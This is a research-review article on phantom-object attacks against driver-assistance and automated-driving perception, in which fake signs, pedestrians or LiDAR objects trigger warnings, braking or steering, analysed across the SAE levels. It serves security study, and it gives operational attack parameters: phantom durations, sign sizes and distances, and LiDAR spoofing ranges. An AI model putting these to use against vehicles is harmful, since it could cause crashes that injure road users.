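# Phantom-object attacks on vehicle perception: how spoofed signs and obstacles cause warnings, braking or steering at each automation level

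## Phantom objects and the SAE levels of driving automation

A phantom-object attack shows a vehicle's sensors a sign, person, car or obstacle that is not really there, so that the vehicle warns its driver, brakes, changes speed or steers. In one test in *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) hid a stop sign for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on a roadside screen. A Tesla Model X of the time, running on Autopilot (Tesla's combined steering and speed control), detected the sign and stopped in the middle of the road.

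The effect of a phantom object depends a good deal on which driving feature is on and whether a person or the software is responsible for catching the mistake. Engineers and regulators describe this division of labour on a scale from 0 to 5, first published in 2014 by SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry. Researchers who study phantoms also use the scale, but not all of them use it the way SAE does, and the difference affects which cars appear able to brake for objects that aren't there.

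### What counts as a phantom

Nassi and colleagues, most of them at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, define a phantom as a "depthless visual object" that makes an advanced driver-assistance system (ADAS) perceive it and treat it as real. The term ADAS covers electronics that warn a driver or help with braking and steering. A phantom is depthless because it is a flat picture of a pedestrian, truck or traffic sign, either projected onto a wall or road or shown on a digital billboard.

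A split-second phantom is one that appears so briefly that a human driver is unlikely to notice it. The group's definition loosely gives "a few milliseconds", but their Tesla demonstrations used an eighth of a second or more. *MobilBye* (Nassi, Ben-Netanel and colleagues, 2019) found that an aftermarket Mobileye camera, which reads signs for the driver, needed about 100 milliseconds and missed anything shorter. A camera that captures many frames a second can detect a phantom in a tenth of a second, while a driver may miss it or take it for part of the advertisement. Brevity matters much less in a car where nobody is watching the road.

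Nassi and colleagues insist that phantoms are not ordinary bugs that a programmer could fix by adding a condition to the code. Developers train an object detector on labelled pictures of real signs and people, and the detector learns the outlines and colours that go with each label. A good picture of a pedestrian has the same outlines and colours, so unless the training set also contains projections labelled "fake", the detector does not learn to tell the picture from a real pedestrian.

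Later papers use "phantom" more broadly. In *bAdvertisement* (2022), the phantom is a road sign worked into a printed advertisement, where neither passing drivers nor the printing house's staff would notice it. In *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025), roadside mirrors, rather than an image, create a false obstacle in a laser sensor's data, and the test vehicle's planning software stops the vehicle. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses "phantom attack" to mean projecting false lane lines, markers or obstacles, which typically causes a large steering deviation. Unlike a split-second phantom, this projection lasts eight seconds and looks authentic to people as well as to the camera.

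In all these uses, the sensors report a sign or object that is not physically there. The broad sense is more useful for understanding the controls, because planning software receives much the same input (an obstacle of a certain kind at a certain distance) whether a projector or a mirror produced it. "Phantom braking" is different because it covers any braking without a real hazard, whatever the cause, and most reported cases involve no known attacker.

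Creating a false object also differs from hiding or altering a real one. An attacker who hides a stop sign from the detector wants the car to drive on through the junction; an attacker who creates a stop sign wants it to halt where it has no reason to. Altering sits in between: stickers or graffiti leave a real sign standing but change what the software reads. (Some attacks never touch the scene at all and change the pixels after the camera has captured them, which supposes some access to the data inside the vehicle. A phantom only has to be in view.)

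*Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) calls the first two types "appearing" and "hiding" attacks, and gives a reason why they are not equally hard. It tested attacks against commercial traffic sign recognition (TSR), the camera software that finds and reads road signs, and found that these systems commonly remember a detected sign until the need to react has passed, for instance when the car passes the sign's position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign therefore has to prevent detection along the whole approach, while creating a sign may take only one false detection. In the paper's mathematical model, too, hiding is at least as hard as creating wherever the system has this kind of memory.

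### From the sensor to the brakes

Cars that assist or replace the driver observe the road mainly with cameras, radar and LiDAR, in combinations that vary by model. A camera records light and colour and is the only one of these sensors that can properly read signs, but a single image does not directly measure distance. Radar sends out radio waves and uses the echoes to measure how far away an object is and how fast it is approaching, but gives only a coarse idea of its shape. LiDAR times reflected laser pulses to build a cloud of points that gives both distance and shape. A pedestrian projected onto the road therefore appears as a person in the camera image, while the radar detects no obstacle there.

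Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey that draws on 121 papers about sensor attacks, describe the software behind these sensors as a chain of modules, each feeding the next:

- Detection finds objects in the sensor data and classifies them, for example as a car, a pedestrian or a speed limit sign.
- Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one estimate of the surroundings. Where the sensors disagree, the design of the fusion step settles which of them prevails.
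- Tracking links detections from one moment to the next, so that a string of separate sightings becomes one vehicle with a position, a speed and a history.
- Prediction extends each track into the near future and estimates where the object will be.
- Planning chooses what the car should do in view of those predictions: keep going, slow down, stop or move over.
- Control turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands.

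Zhang and colleagues illustrate the chain with a false vehicle that an attacker injects into LiDAR data. Modern sensors and robust detectors make it hard to spoof an object closer than about five metres, so an attacker would struggle to trigger immediate hard braking by placing the false vehicle right in front of the bumper. Zhang and colleagues consider it more feasible to create a moving false vehicle at medium range and maintain it over many frames. The tracker then treats it as a persistent object, and the prediction module extends its path until it conflicts with the car's own. The planner brakes hard to avoid the predicted collision.

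This example comes from analysis, not a road test. Working separately, two experts drew each such graph from the published literature and then reconciled their versions, and fifteen other specialists commented. The example does show why an attack can fool a detector without affecting the vehicle's movement. A false detection can be discarded at the fusion step because another sensor outweighs it, or at the tracking step because it flickered. An "attack success rate", the share of trials in which an attack had its defined effect, therefore means little unless the reader knows whether that effect was a detection or a movement of the vehicle.

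The Model X reacted to projected images even though it had radar and ultrasonic sensors. Sensor fusion seems a natural way to reject such images, since radar and LiDAR should detect nothing there. Nassi and colleagues believe, without inside knowledge of Tesla's software, that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and acts on a camera detection even when no other sensor confirms it. This is plausible, since ignoring a real pedestrian is a worse mistake than reacting to a phantom.

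Not every product has the whole chain. The Mobileye unit in the 2019 tests consists of a windshield camera and a small display, so it can only give the driver visual and audible alerts. Some developers instead train a single network to go from sensor data to driving commands, an approach known as end-to-end driving. Zhang and colleagues leave such systems out of their survey, and their step-by-step account doesn't apply to a network without a separate tracker or planner.

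### The six levels

SAE International defines its levels of driving automation in J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). ISO, the international standards organisation, publishes a technically equivalent edition, and iTeh's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* reproduces its opening pages. Both editions centre on the "dynamic driving task", which the levels divide between a human and a machine. This task is everything a driver does in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, accelerating and braking, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not choosing the destination or the route.

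SAE also issues a simplified chart for the public. *Autonomous Vehicles*, a handout from the US public-education campaign PAVE, reprints it. The table below follows the chart and uses the level names from J3016.

| SAE level | What the feature does | What the human must do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | Gives warnings and momentary assistance | Drive and supervise constantly | Automatic emergency braking, blind spot warning, lane departure warning |
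| 1, driver assistance | Supports the driver with steering or with braking and acceleration | Drive and supervise constantly | Lane centering or adaptive cruise control |
| 2, partial driving automation | Supports the driver with steering and with braking and acceleration | Drive and supervise constantly | Lane centering and adaptive cruise control at the same time |
| 3, conditional driving automation | Drives the vehicle under limited conditions | Take over when the feature requests it | Traffic jam chauffeur |
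| 4, high driving automation | Drives the vehicle under limited conditions | Nothing; the feature will not require a takeover | Local driverless taxi |
| 5, full driving automation | Drives the vehicle under all conditions | Nothing; the feature will not require a takeover | Like level 4, but everywhere |

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) brakes briefly when it predicts a collision. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) continuously controls the car's speed and its gap to the vehicle ahead, and lane centering steers continuously to keep the car in its lane.

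The main division on the scale is between levels 2 and 3. Up to level 2, the person in the driver's seat is driving, even with feet off the pedals and hands off the wheel, and must brake or steer whenever safety requires it. From level 3 upward, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is on. According to the ISO edition at iTeh, a level 1 or 2 feature does only a limited part of detecting and responding to objects, while a system at level 3 or above does all of it. This may be the most important distinction in the document for phantom attacks, because it determines whether the driver or the system is responsible for recognizing that a projected pedestrian isn't real.

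Level 3 still relies on a person as a backup. If the system fails or reaches the edge of the conditions it can handle, it prompts the person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds in the meantime. At levels 4 and 5, the system must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe stop by itself.

SAE International states that one vehicle may offer features at several levels, and that the level at any moment is that of the feature in use. "A level 2 car" is therefore shorthand at best, and a driver could encounter the same phantom at different levels during a single trip. For example, a driver might leave home at level 0, with only background emergency braking active. On the main road she turns on adaptive cruise control and is at level 1, then adds lane centering and is at level 2. If her car has a traffic jam feature that takes over the driving, she reaches level 3 in the evening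 queue, then returns to level 0 when she takes the wheel again at the exit.

The levels also describe what each party is supposed to do, regardless of what they actually do. In SAE's example, a driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

The lower levels matter most on the road in 2026. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tells the American public that even the highest level of automation available to consumers requires the driver's undivided attention. Carmakers have sold a few level 3 systems, mainly for use on German motorways, but S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) reports that they are pulling back. BMW is discontinuing its system in this year's revision of the 7 Series, and S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS. The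 systems cost €6,000 to €7,000 and until recently worked only in good weather at up to 60 km/h. The manufacturer is liable while one is active. Carmakers are focusing on what they call "level 2+", a term outside SAE's scale that usually means level 2 with hands-free driving on some roads. The driver stays responsible. Level 4 exists in driverless taxis such as Waymo's, and no system had reached level 5 by early 2026, according to *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE*, a reference note in the Russian newspaper Kommersant.

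### Where the phantom papers and SAE part ways

Papers on phantom attacks often describe what an attack would do at each SAE level, such as causing a false alarm at one and sudden braking at another. These descriptions are hard to compare because papers differ in which functions they assign to each level.

Nassi and colleagues follow the SAE definitions most closely in their 2019 tests. They describe level 0 as the level at which the driver controls everything and receives only alerts, and they place the Mobileye 630 PRO there. A 2023 overview from the same line of research, written for general computing readers, first puts alerts about lane departure and speeding at level 1, stopping the car before an imminent collision at level 2, and steering to a destination at levels 3 to 5. Its later definition of a phantom attack, however, puts the collision alarm at level 0 and sudden braking at level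 2. The *bAdvertisement* paper puts false notifications and alarms at levels 0 and 1, and braking or swerving at level 2 and above.

This confusion also appears outside security research. The newspaper Kommersant gives emergency braking as an example of what a car does by itself at level 3.

None of these matches SAE's chart on braking. The chart lists both warnings and AEB at level 0, and a level 1 feature such as adaptive cruise control can control the brakes continuously. Lane centering alone is also a level 1 feature, so steering doesn't require level 3 or even level 2. The confusion probably comes from treating the levels as a ladder of abilities, with warnings first, then braking, then steering. SAE sorts features by how much of the driving task they take over, and for how long. Braking hard for one second is drastic, but it takes over almost none of the driving task, because the person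 at the wheel is driving both before and after it.

The text of J3016 goes further than the chart and leaves such functions out of the classification altogether. It covers automation that performs part or all of the driving task "on a sustained basis". SAE International excludes AEB, electronic stability control and lane keeping assistance because they intervene only momentarily and do not change the driver's role, and it excludes warnings because they automate nothing. The chart therefore places AEB at level 0, while the text gives it no level. *SAE refines AD and ADAS level definitions* (Butcher, 2021) reports that the 2021 revision added the reasoning behind this exclusion as part of an effort to clarify concepts that people had misinterpreted.

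Another, smaller difference is that the text uses "driver support feature" for levels 1 and 2, while the chart uses it for levels 0 to 2. The chart's usage is more convenient for discussing phantoms because it covers every feature that a human driver has to supervise. The wording will probably change again, since ISO lists its edition as due for revision. In SAE International's interview *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind J3016 speaks of keeping the document at a high "Constitution" level and letting other SAE task forces write definitions for particular areas.

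American safety agencies treat momentary functions much as the chart does. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a one-page summary, renames level 0 "momentary driver assistance" and includes "emergency safety interventions" in it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes, uses no level numbers in its *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems*. It separates warnings and momentary assistance from features that support steering or speed, and names the function in each case. Focusing on the function also helps when reading the phantom literature, which usually identifies the function correctly even when it gives the wrong level.

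A phantom can cause braking even in a car with no sustained automation engaged. Suppose a driver has both hands on the wheel, with cruise control and lane centering off. By the scale in *bAdvertisement*, or the one that opens the 2023 overview, a phantom pedestrian could at most set off a false alarm. By SAE's chart, her car is at level 0 and may still brake, because AEB works without the driver engaging it. Whether a particular AEB system would brake for a particular projection can't be determined from the car's automation level, because it depends on the system's sensors and how much confirmation it requires.

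The same point complicates tests at higher levels. SAE International notes that vehicles at any level of automation may have crash avoidance features, so a car tested at level 2 may also have AEB. If it brakes for a phantom, testers cannot tell from the level alone whether the cruise control or the emergency system gave the command. This distinction disappears only at level 3 and above, where J3016 counts collision avoidance as part of the automated driving system.

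## How a false detection becomes a warning, braking or steering

A car brakes for a falsely detected pedestrian only if no later module rejects the detection and a feature that responds to pedestrians is active. The same software processes signs differently, so it helps to trace a few phantoms separately.

### A pedestrian, a stop sign and a speed limit

Suppose a car is travelling at 54 km/h (15 metres a second) towards a projected picture of a pedestrian. The camera's detector first has to find the pedestrian in a single image, or frame, with enough confidence to report it. At the fusion step, radar or LiDAR has detected only empty road, so the system accepts the false detection only if its designers let a camera detection stand alone or outweigh the other sensors. The tracker then needs repeated detections before it treats the pedestrian as a lasting object, but after that it usually keeps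 the track through a missed frame or two.

The planner's response depends mostly on where the false object appears. A false pedestrian on the pavement may make the car drive a little more cautiously, while one standing in the car's planned path, or apparently walking into it, can cause the planner to call for braking. Finally, the car can brake only if it has a feature that controls the brakes. A car that can only warn the driver will sound an alarm instead.

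Radar and LiDAR are much less useful as a check on a stop sign. If the sign appears on a roadside screen, there is even a solid object in the right place for them to detect. A stored map is a better check because it shows where the junctions are, so the car could reject a stop sign in the middle of a block. Zhang and colleagues therefore list "no map data" as a condition for sign attacks in their survey. A sign also doesn't move, so the prediction module has no motion to extrapolate, and a system that stores detected signs may need to detect one only briefly. The planner still has to determine that the sign applies to the car's lane and direction.

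Some feature must then act on the false detection. Adaptive cruise control (ACC), as usually defined, responds to the vehicle ahead and ignores signs, so in many cars a false stop sign would only produce a dashboard icon. The Tesla that stopped for a sign in an advertisement evidently had software that acts on stop signs.

A false speed limit passes detection in much the same way as a false obstacle, but it gives the planner a number. Distance hardly matters, because there is no collision to avoid. If the feature adopts the limits it reads, a false 30 on a 90 km/h road slows the car, and a false 90 in a 30 zone could speed it up. If it only displays them, the driver sees the wrong limit. A limit normally stays in force until another sign or the map replaces it, so a fraction of a second of false input can affect a long stretch of driving.

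Zhang and colleagues classify sign errors as indirect. A misread sign leads to braking or a collision only in carefully designed scenarios, whereas a false object straight ahead gives the vehicle an obvious reason to stop. They also note that researchers usually demonstrate sign attacks with stop signs, whose consequences are intuitive, and have studied other signs less.

### The System Error Propagation Graph

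The survey's main tool is the System Error Propagation Graph, a diagram of how an attack on a sensor could end in a movement of the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues define it as a directed hypergraph $G = (V, T)$, where $V$ is a set of nodes and $T$ is a set of transitions between them. Unlike an arrow in an ordinary graph, which joins one node to one other, an arrow in a hypergraph can start from several nodes at once. This suits sensor fusion, where camera and LiDAR errors both feed into one estimate.

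The nodes come in three types: physical attacks, errors inside the system, and impacts such as braking or a collision. Each node has six attributes. Four of them have three grades each:

- precision, or how exactly the attacker controls the error;
- continuity, or how reliably the error recurs from frame to frame;
- intensity, or how far the error exceeds ordinary faults;
- distance between the vehicle and the place where the error appears.

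The other two attributes are true or false, and record whether the victim vehicle is moving and whether the error changes over time, as the position of a moving phantom does. Each transition has a condition on these attributes, and the error propagates only if the condition holds. By default, an error keeps its attributes as it passes from node to node, but several rules change them or stop the error from propagating.

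An attack that succeeds in fewer than 90% of frames can rate no higher than medium for continuity. A tracking error requires at least medium continuity, and a prediction error requires high continuity. Both also require an error that changes over time. However, the tracker can raise continuity from medium to high because it retains an object between detections.

A small calculation shows why that upgrade matters so much. If a phantom fools the detector in 80% of frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of ten successes in a row is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. A tracker that accepts any three detections out of five would confirm the same phantom about 94% of the time. (Real trackers have varied rules, and errors in neighbouring frames are rarely independent, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.)

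A false reading gets through fusion only if it dominates the combined estimate. It can cause braking or a collision only if the error is close to a moving vehicle. A distant object can meet this condition if the prediction module extends its path until it comes near the vehicle. The graph labels a transition "scenario-dependent" when the outcome depends on the road layout or on what the car is about to do.

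In their survey's entry for the original phantom work, Zhang and colleagues label the false camera detection as low continuity and give a camera-only system as the condition for braking. Neither label fits very well. Low continuity means an effect in a single frame, but a phantom lasting an eighth of a second spans at least two frames in any camera that captures 16 or more a second. The Model X also had radar, so the condition should probably be that the camera outweighs any other sensors.

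The grades are expert judgements without probabilities. Fifteen specialists each checked a graph for a paper they had written or knew well. On each of six aspects, at least 90% rated the graph correct or largely correct, but only 53% approved of how it represented uncertainty. The graph is best read as a list of conditions an attack must meet, since it doesn't show how often a real car would meet them.

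### Two paths from a false LiDAR object to the brakes

Zhang and colleagues apply the graph to their example of a false vehicle detected by LiDAR. An attacker creates the false vehicle by firing timed laser pulses into the sensor. Two paths in the graph lead from this detection to hard braking.

In the first path, the LiDAR detector reports a false vehicle just ahead, the LiDAR reading outweighs the camera's during fusion, and the planner brakes. This path requires no tracking or prediction error, but the false vehicle must appear close. Spoofing is difficult within about five metres because a nearby object returns a dense set of laser points, and an attacker can inject only a limited number within a narrow angle.

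But "close" in the graph has no fixed length. The survey defines it as close enough to trigger an immediate response, and that depends on speed. To stop from speed $v$ within distance $d$, a car needs a steady deceleration of

$$a = \frac{v^2}{2d}$$

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the approval rules for a kind of level 3 system, counts any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre. At 15 m/s, a stationary object reaches that threshold when it is 22.5 metres away. At 130 km/h the distance is about 130 metres, and only below about 25 km/h does it shrink to five metres. (The formula leaves out processing delay, which would lengthen all three.)

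The five-metre difficulty is therefore an objection to the first path mainly in slow traffic. In faster traffic, a false stationary vehicle could be several car lengths away and still require hard braking, provided it persists long enough for the planner to accept it. Measurements are needed to establish whether lasers can reliably produce such objects at those distances.

The second path starts with a moving false vehicle at medium range. In the graph, its error changes over time and has medium continuity, so it can enter the tracker. The tracker raises its continuity to high, which qualifies it for prediction. Prediction then changes its distance from medium to close, which meets the condition for braking.

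As an invented example, suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s and the false vehicle is 30 metres ahead in the next lane, travelling at 5 m/s and drifting towards the car's lane at 1.5 m/s. After two seconds, the car is predicted to have covered 30 metres and the false vehicle 10, leaving a gap of 10 metres. The false vehicle would also have moved three metres sideways, most of a lane's width. To match its speed before closing that gap, the car would have to brake at 5 m/s², the regulation's threshold for an emergency.

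However, a planner that acts on the prediction immediately needs to brake at only about 1.7 m/s², because it has the full 30 metres to lose the same 10 m/s. Early prediction can therefore make needless braking gentler. In the survey, this path ends in hard braking, which seems most likely when the predicted conflict is near or arises suddenly.

Real software may also block the second path. Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, smooths an object's recorded trajectory before predicting its future motion, and may skip prediction if the object isn't moving fast enough. Its neural predictor, the part that earlier studies had fooled, runs only when the object is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Zhang and colleagues cite these details to warn against testing attacks on oversimplified pipelines, where one model simply feeds the next.

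In one of their own trials on recorded driving data, a new track with less than half a second of motion history received no prediction. A phantom lasting an eighth of a second would be too short for the second path in such a pipeline, unless the tracker retained it for much longer than the camera saw it. It would have to work as a static obstacle instead, and according to the survey, even a static obstacle must persist over multiple frames before it triggers braking. Moving phantoms have to last longer still, and earlier work by Zhang found that sustaining a prediction error over six frames is substantially harder than producing it in one.

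The largest gap in the evidence is at the fusion step. The survey's main table lists 59 attacks on object detection or localization, and researchers had evaluated only four of them with sensor fusion running. For most of the rest, the literature shows that one sensor's software can be wrong, but not whether the fusion step would have accepted the error.

### What each level can do with the error

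The table applies this reasoning to the SAE levels. "D" marks a cell deduced from what the feature is designed to do rather than from a test. The unmarked cells follow from the SAE definitions, the United Nations regulation or, for the stop sign at level 2, the Tesla demonstration. Any car in the table may also have automatic emergency braking (AEB).

| SAE level | Available response | False pedestrian | False stop sign | False speed limit | Who can correct it | Fallback |
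|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warning or momentary braking | Collision alarm or brief hard braking (D) | Icon or alert (D) | Wrong limit on the display, perhaps a speeding alert (D) | Driver | Driver, who is already driving |
| 1 | Continuous speed control or continuous steering | As at level 0; some ACC systems may also slow down (D) | Usually an icon or alert only (D) | Speed change if ACC adopts the limits it reads (D) | Driver | Driver |
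| 2 | Continuous speed control and steering | Braking by ACC or AEB (D) | Stop in the road, if the feature acts on signs | Speed change if the feature adopts the limits it reads (D) | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | The whole driving task, under limited conditions | Emergency braking, possibly a swerve (D) | Rejection as implausible on a motorway, or a stop (D) | Speed change to obey the false limit (D) | System; the driver can intervene, with some limits | Takeover request, then a stop by the system |
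| 4 and 5 | The whole driving task, at level 5 under all conditions | Braking, then waiting or driving around (D) | Stop, then departure as from a real junction (D) | Speed change unless a map contradicts the sign (D) | System, perhaps with help from remote staff (D) | System stops safely by itself |

At levels 0 to 2 the driver can in principle overrule everything. A separate United Nations regulation on driver control assistance systems, which it treats as level 2, requires that their support not impair the driver's control over the vehicle. But a car braking at 6 m/s² loses 6 m/s in the first second, before many drivers would have worked out that the road is empty. SAE International also notes that a driving automation system may share hardware and software with other systems in the car. One false detection might therefore reach both ACC and AEB, and a driver who cancels ACC could still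 get braking from AEB.

The fallback is easiest to misunderstand at Level 3. The regulation covers automated lane keeping systems. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, the Vehicle Certification Agency's guidance for Britain, describes these as systems that perform the driving task instead of the driver on motorway-type roads. Such a system issues a takeover request (a "transition demand" in the regulation) when it detects that it cannot continue. The reason may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or an unplanned one, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. A technical failure also triggers a request.

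The software treats a phantom pedestrian as a real person in the road, whom the system itself must avoid. The United Nations regulation requires the system to avoid an unobstructed crossing pedestrian at up to 60 km/h, even though it operates only on roads closed to pedestrians. It would therefore brake as hard as necessary without first asking the driver to take over. A phantom that suggested the operating conditions were ending, such as a false roadworks sign, might produce a takeover request instead, though this is a deduction from the rules.

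After a takeover request, the system keeps driving. It must make the request more insistent within four seconds, and if the driver still does nothing, it begins a stopping manoeuvre, normally no earlier than ten seconds after the request. It then aims to slow at no more than 4 m/s². At that rate, a stop from 60 km/h takes about four seconds and 35 metres, and one from 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation permits, takes nine seconds and 163 metres. A system approved for speeds above 60 km/h must be able to change lanes during this manoeuvre, for instance to reach the hard shoulder. A system approved only for lower speeds may stop in its own lane, so if a phantom triggers a request and the driver ignores it, the car could end up stationary in traffic.

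A driver who sees that the road is empty can always override the system's speed control by braking harder than it does, but that is the wrong response to a phantom. Pressing the accelerator "may" override it. During an emergency manoeuvre, the regulation lets the system delay switching itself off until the risk of collision has disappeared, and reduce or suppress any driver input that would create such a risk. These provisions make sense when a driver is about to hit someone by mistake, but the software can't distinguish that driver from one who has correctly recognised a projection. The rules may therefore let the system block the only person able to correct its error.

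The interruption can still be short. The emergency manoeuvre may end once the apparent risk has gone. The system then continues to operate, and the regulation allows the car to drive off again automatically.

At levels 4 and 5, the system is designed to stop safely without a driver when something fails or it reaches the limits of its operating conditions, but this doesn't help when it is confident in a false detection. If a false pedestrian stays in the lane, the planner can wait or look for a way around, and an operator with remote staff might have someone check the camera image. Zhang and colleagues list two untested possibilities. False objects beside the road could make an overcautious planner stop, and a sequence of attacks could hold a vehicle at a junction permanently.

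### Why steering needs more than a detection

The default way to brake for a false obstacle is to slow down in the same lane. A false obstacle can also cause the planner to steer out of the lane, but only if the space next to the lane is free or at least appears free.

Under the United Nations regulation, a level 3 system may swerve across a lane marking only if its sensors cover the front, side and rear well enough to judge the danger. The swerve must be at least as safe as braking, and it must not force another vehicle to brake harder than it can manage. The system must also aim to avoid swerving for a hazard that was within its detection range before it became urgent. This last restriction would be less likely to prevent a swerve if a phantom appeared suddenly, close to the car, than if it was visible from far away.

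An ordinary lane change is gentler, but it requires a reason, such as a slower vehicle ahead or a blocked lane, and room in the target lane. It must not make an approaching vehicle decelerate at more than 3 m/s². A false slow vehicle provides the reason, but whether the car moves over also depends on real traffic, which the attacker may not control. The survey lists a lane change, braking and stalling as possible results of false radar objects, but only for a system that relies on radar alone.

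A false lane boundary can change the car's path without any obstacle or decision to swerve, because lane centering steers by the markings continuously. If a car travelling at 15 m/s follows a false line that departs from the true lane by three degrees, it drifts sideways at about 0.8 metres a second. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane would reach the real marking in a little over a second. In the survey's graph, a lane detection error with high continuity leads through planning to driving off the road. The error must persist because the next correct reading begins to bring the car back.

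The third way is to change the route. A false detour sign could make the car turn, but only if its software uses signs to choose a path, which basic lane centering doesn't do. According to the survey, false satellite positioning can also cause a routing error. In either case, the planner would still check for obstacles and free space during the turn.

### Why a car may brake on weak evidence

Nassi and colleagues attribute the Tesla's behaviour to a "better safe than sorry" policy. Such a policy may require little evidence, as a short calculation shows.

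Let $p$ be the probability, given all the sensor data, that the object is real. Let $C_f$ be the cost of braking needlessly and $C_c$ the cost of a collision that the car fails to prevent. Assume for now that braking always prevents the collision and costs nothing when the object is real. If the car brakes, its expected cost is $(1-p)C_f$. If it carries on, the expected cost is $pC_c$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

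$$pC_c > (1-p)C_f$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_c}$$

If an unnecessary stop is assigned a harm of 1 and hitting a pedestrian a harm of 99, the car should brake once the probability of a pedestrian reaches 1%. If its probabilities are accurate and it brakes for 100 objects exactly at that threshold, on average 99 of the stops will be unnecessary, and their combined harm will equal that of the one collision prevented. These values are illustrative, and a particular car's software may not calculate a threshold explicitly. But any designer who considers hitting a pedestrian far worse than an unnecessary stop will end up with a low threshold.

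By the same arithmetic, a second sensor may help less than one would expect. Suppose the camera data alone put the probability of a real pedestrian at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, and radar then detects nothing. If the radar misses one real pedestrian in ten and correctly reports an empty road 99% of the time, its result multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.99, or about 0.1. The odds fall to roughly 0.9 to 1, a probability of about 48%, which is much lower than before but still 48 times the threshold.

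The radar would have to miss no more than about one pedestrian in a thousand to bring the probability below 1%. This assumes the sensors' errors are independent, and the figures are again invented. A car can therefore combine its sensor readings sensibly and still brake for a flat picture. The weak point is the camera's 90% estimate, because training a detector only on real pedestrians does nothing to make it less confident about a good projection.

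The threshold rises if braking would only partly prevent the harm. If braking removes a share $e$ of the collision cost, $eC_c$ replaces $C_c$ in the formula. With $e$ at one half, the 1% threshold becomes about 2%. The threshold also depends on the response. A needless warning does very little harm, so a warning system can act on even weaker evidence, as long as the driver doesn't learn to ignore it. A needless swerve is much worse than a needless stop on an empty road. If its cost were 20 on the same scale, the threshold for swerving would be about 17%.

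The formula also assumes the car must decide at once, but in practice it can often wait a few more frames. Waiting 0.2 seconds at 15 m/s uses up three metres. That hardly matters when an object is 80 metres away, but at 25 metres it raises the deceleration needed to stop from 4.5 to about 5.1 m/s². A designer can therefore require distant objects to be detected for longer before the car reacts, but has to accept a shorter detection period for near ones. This may be why a brief phantom close to the car can succeed where a distant one of the same duration fails.

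### What needless braking does to the car behind

The cost of a false alarm depends largely on the traffic behind. Suppose two cars travel at the same speed and the first suddenly slows for a phantom. If the driver behind copies the speed change exactly, but after a delay $t$, then the second car travels at the higher speed for $t$ seconds longer than the first. The gap between them shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay:

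$$\text{gap lost} = \Delta v \times t$$

If a car slows by 6 m/s and the car behind copies its braking exactly after a 1.5-second delay, the gap between them shrinks by 9 metres, however sharply the first car brakes. At 15 m/s, a driver following one second behind has a gap of 15 metres and keeps 6 of them, but a driver half a second behind has only 7.5 metres and hits the car in front.

If the first car stops completely, it loses its whole speed $v$ and the gap shrinks by $vt$. A follower who keeps a time gap of $h$ seconds starts $vh$ behind, so the cars collide if the delay $t$ is longer than $h$. At 60 km/h, the United Nations regulation requires a level 3 car to stay at least 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 metres, behind the vehicle ahead. A human driver who kept the same gap and reacted after 1.5 seconds would lose 25 metres of it and stop less than two metres behind the first car.

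That margin assumes both cars brake equally hard. If the first car brakes at 8 m/s² and the second at only 6 m/s², the second needs almost six metres more to stop, and the cars collide. The second driver might well brake less firmly at first, since there is no pedestrian ahead to explain the brake lights.

A close follower raises $C_f$ in the threshold formula. On an empty road, the harm from a false alarm is mostly discomfort, but with a lorry half a second behind, a false alarm may cause a serious crash. If $C_f$ rises from 1 to 33 while the harm from the collision ahead stays at 99, the threshold rises from 1% to 25%. A car can raise its threshold this way only if it senses the traffic behind and its braking software uses that information. Otherwise it brakes on the same weak evidence whether or not the road behind is empty.

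## Tests of systems that read signs and warn the driver

Much of the experimental evidence on phantom signs comes from systems that can't brake for them, or from cars in which researchers watched only the dashboard. The results are easy to observe because a false speed limit appears on the display. But they show only whether the system accepts a phantom sign as real, not whether a car would brake for it.

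### An add-on camera that reads speed limits

The Mobileye 630 PRO, a windshield camera and display, reads speed limit signs and warns about lane departures, pedestrians and vehicles ahead. In *MobilBye*, Nassi and colleagues tested only how it reads speed limit signs. They projected a sign onto a screen, drove a Renault Captur fitted with the device towards the screen at about 25 km/h, and varied one property of the sign at a time.

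The device accepted projected signs in every colour scheme tested, including a black and white speed limit sign. It did not read a speed limit placed inside a triangle, rectangle, pentagon, hexagon, star, arrow or irregular polygon. It never detected a sign less than 16 centimetres across, and it detected larger ones from roughly 5 to 16 metres away. A car travelling at 25 km/h covers 16 metres in 2.3 seconds, so at that speed the camera would have at most 2.3 seconds to read a projected sign.

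To measure the effect of daylight, the group made 20 drives in every hour of the day. The projected sign worked at all hours, but most often in the evening and at night, as one would expect of a projected image. A different projector would have given different rates.

The minimum display time of about 100 milliseconds probably reflects the camera's frame rate. The security company Kaspersky, describing the group's later work, puts it at about 125 milliseconds at 60 km/h, during which the car travels two metres.

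Nassi and colleagues projected 21 numbers as speed limits, most of them implausible, and recorded what the display showed.

| Number on the projected sign | Number on the display |
|---|---|
| 5 | 5 |
| 69 | 60 |
| 71 | 70 |
| 88 | 80 |
| 180 and 190 | 110 |
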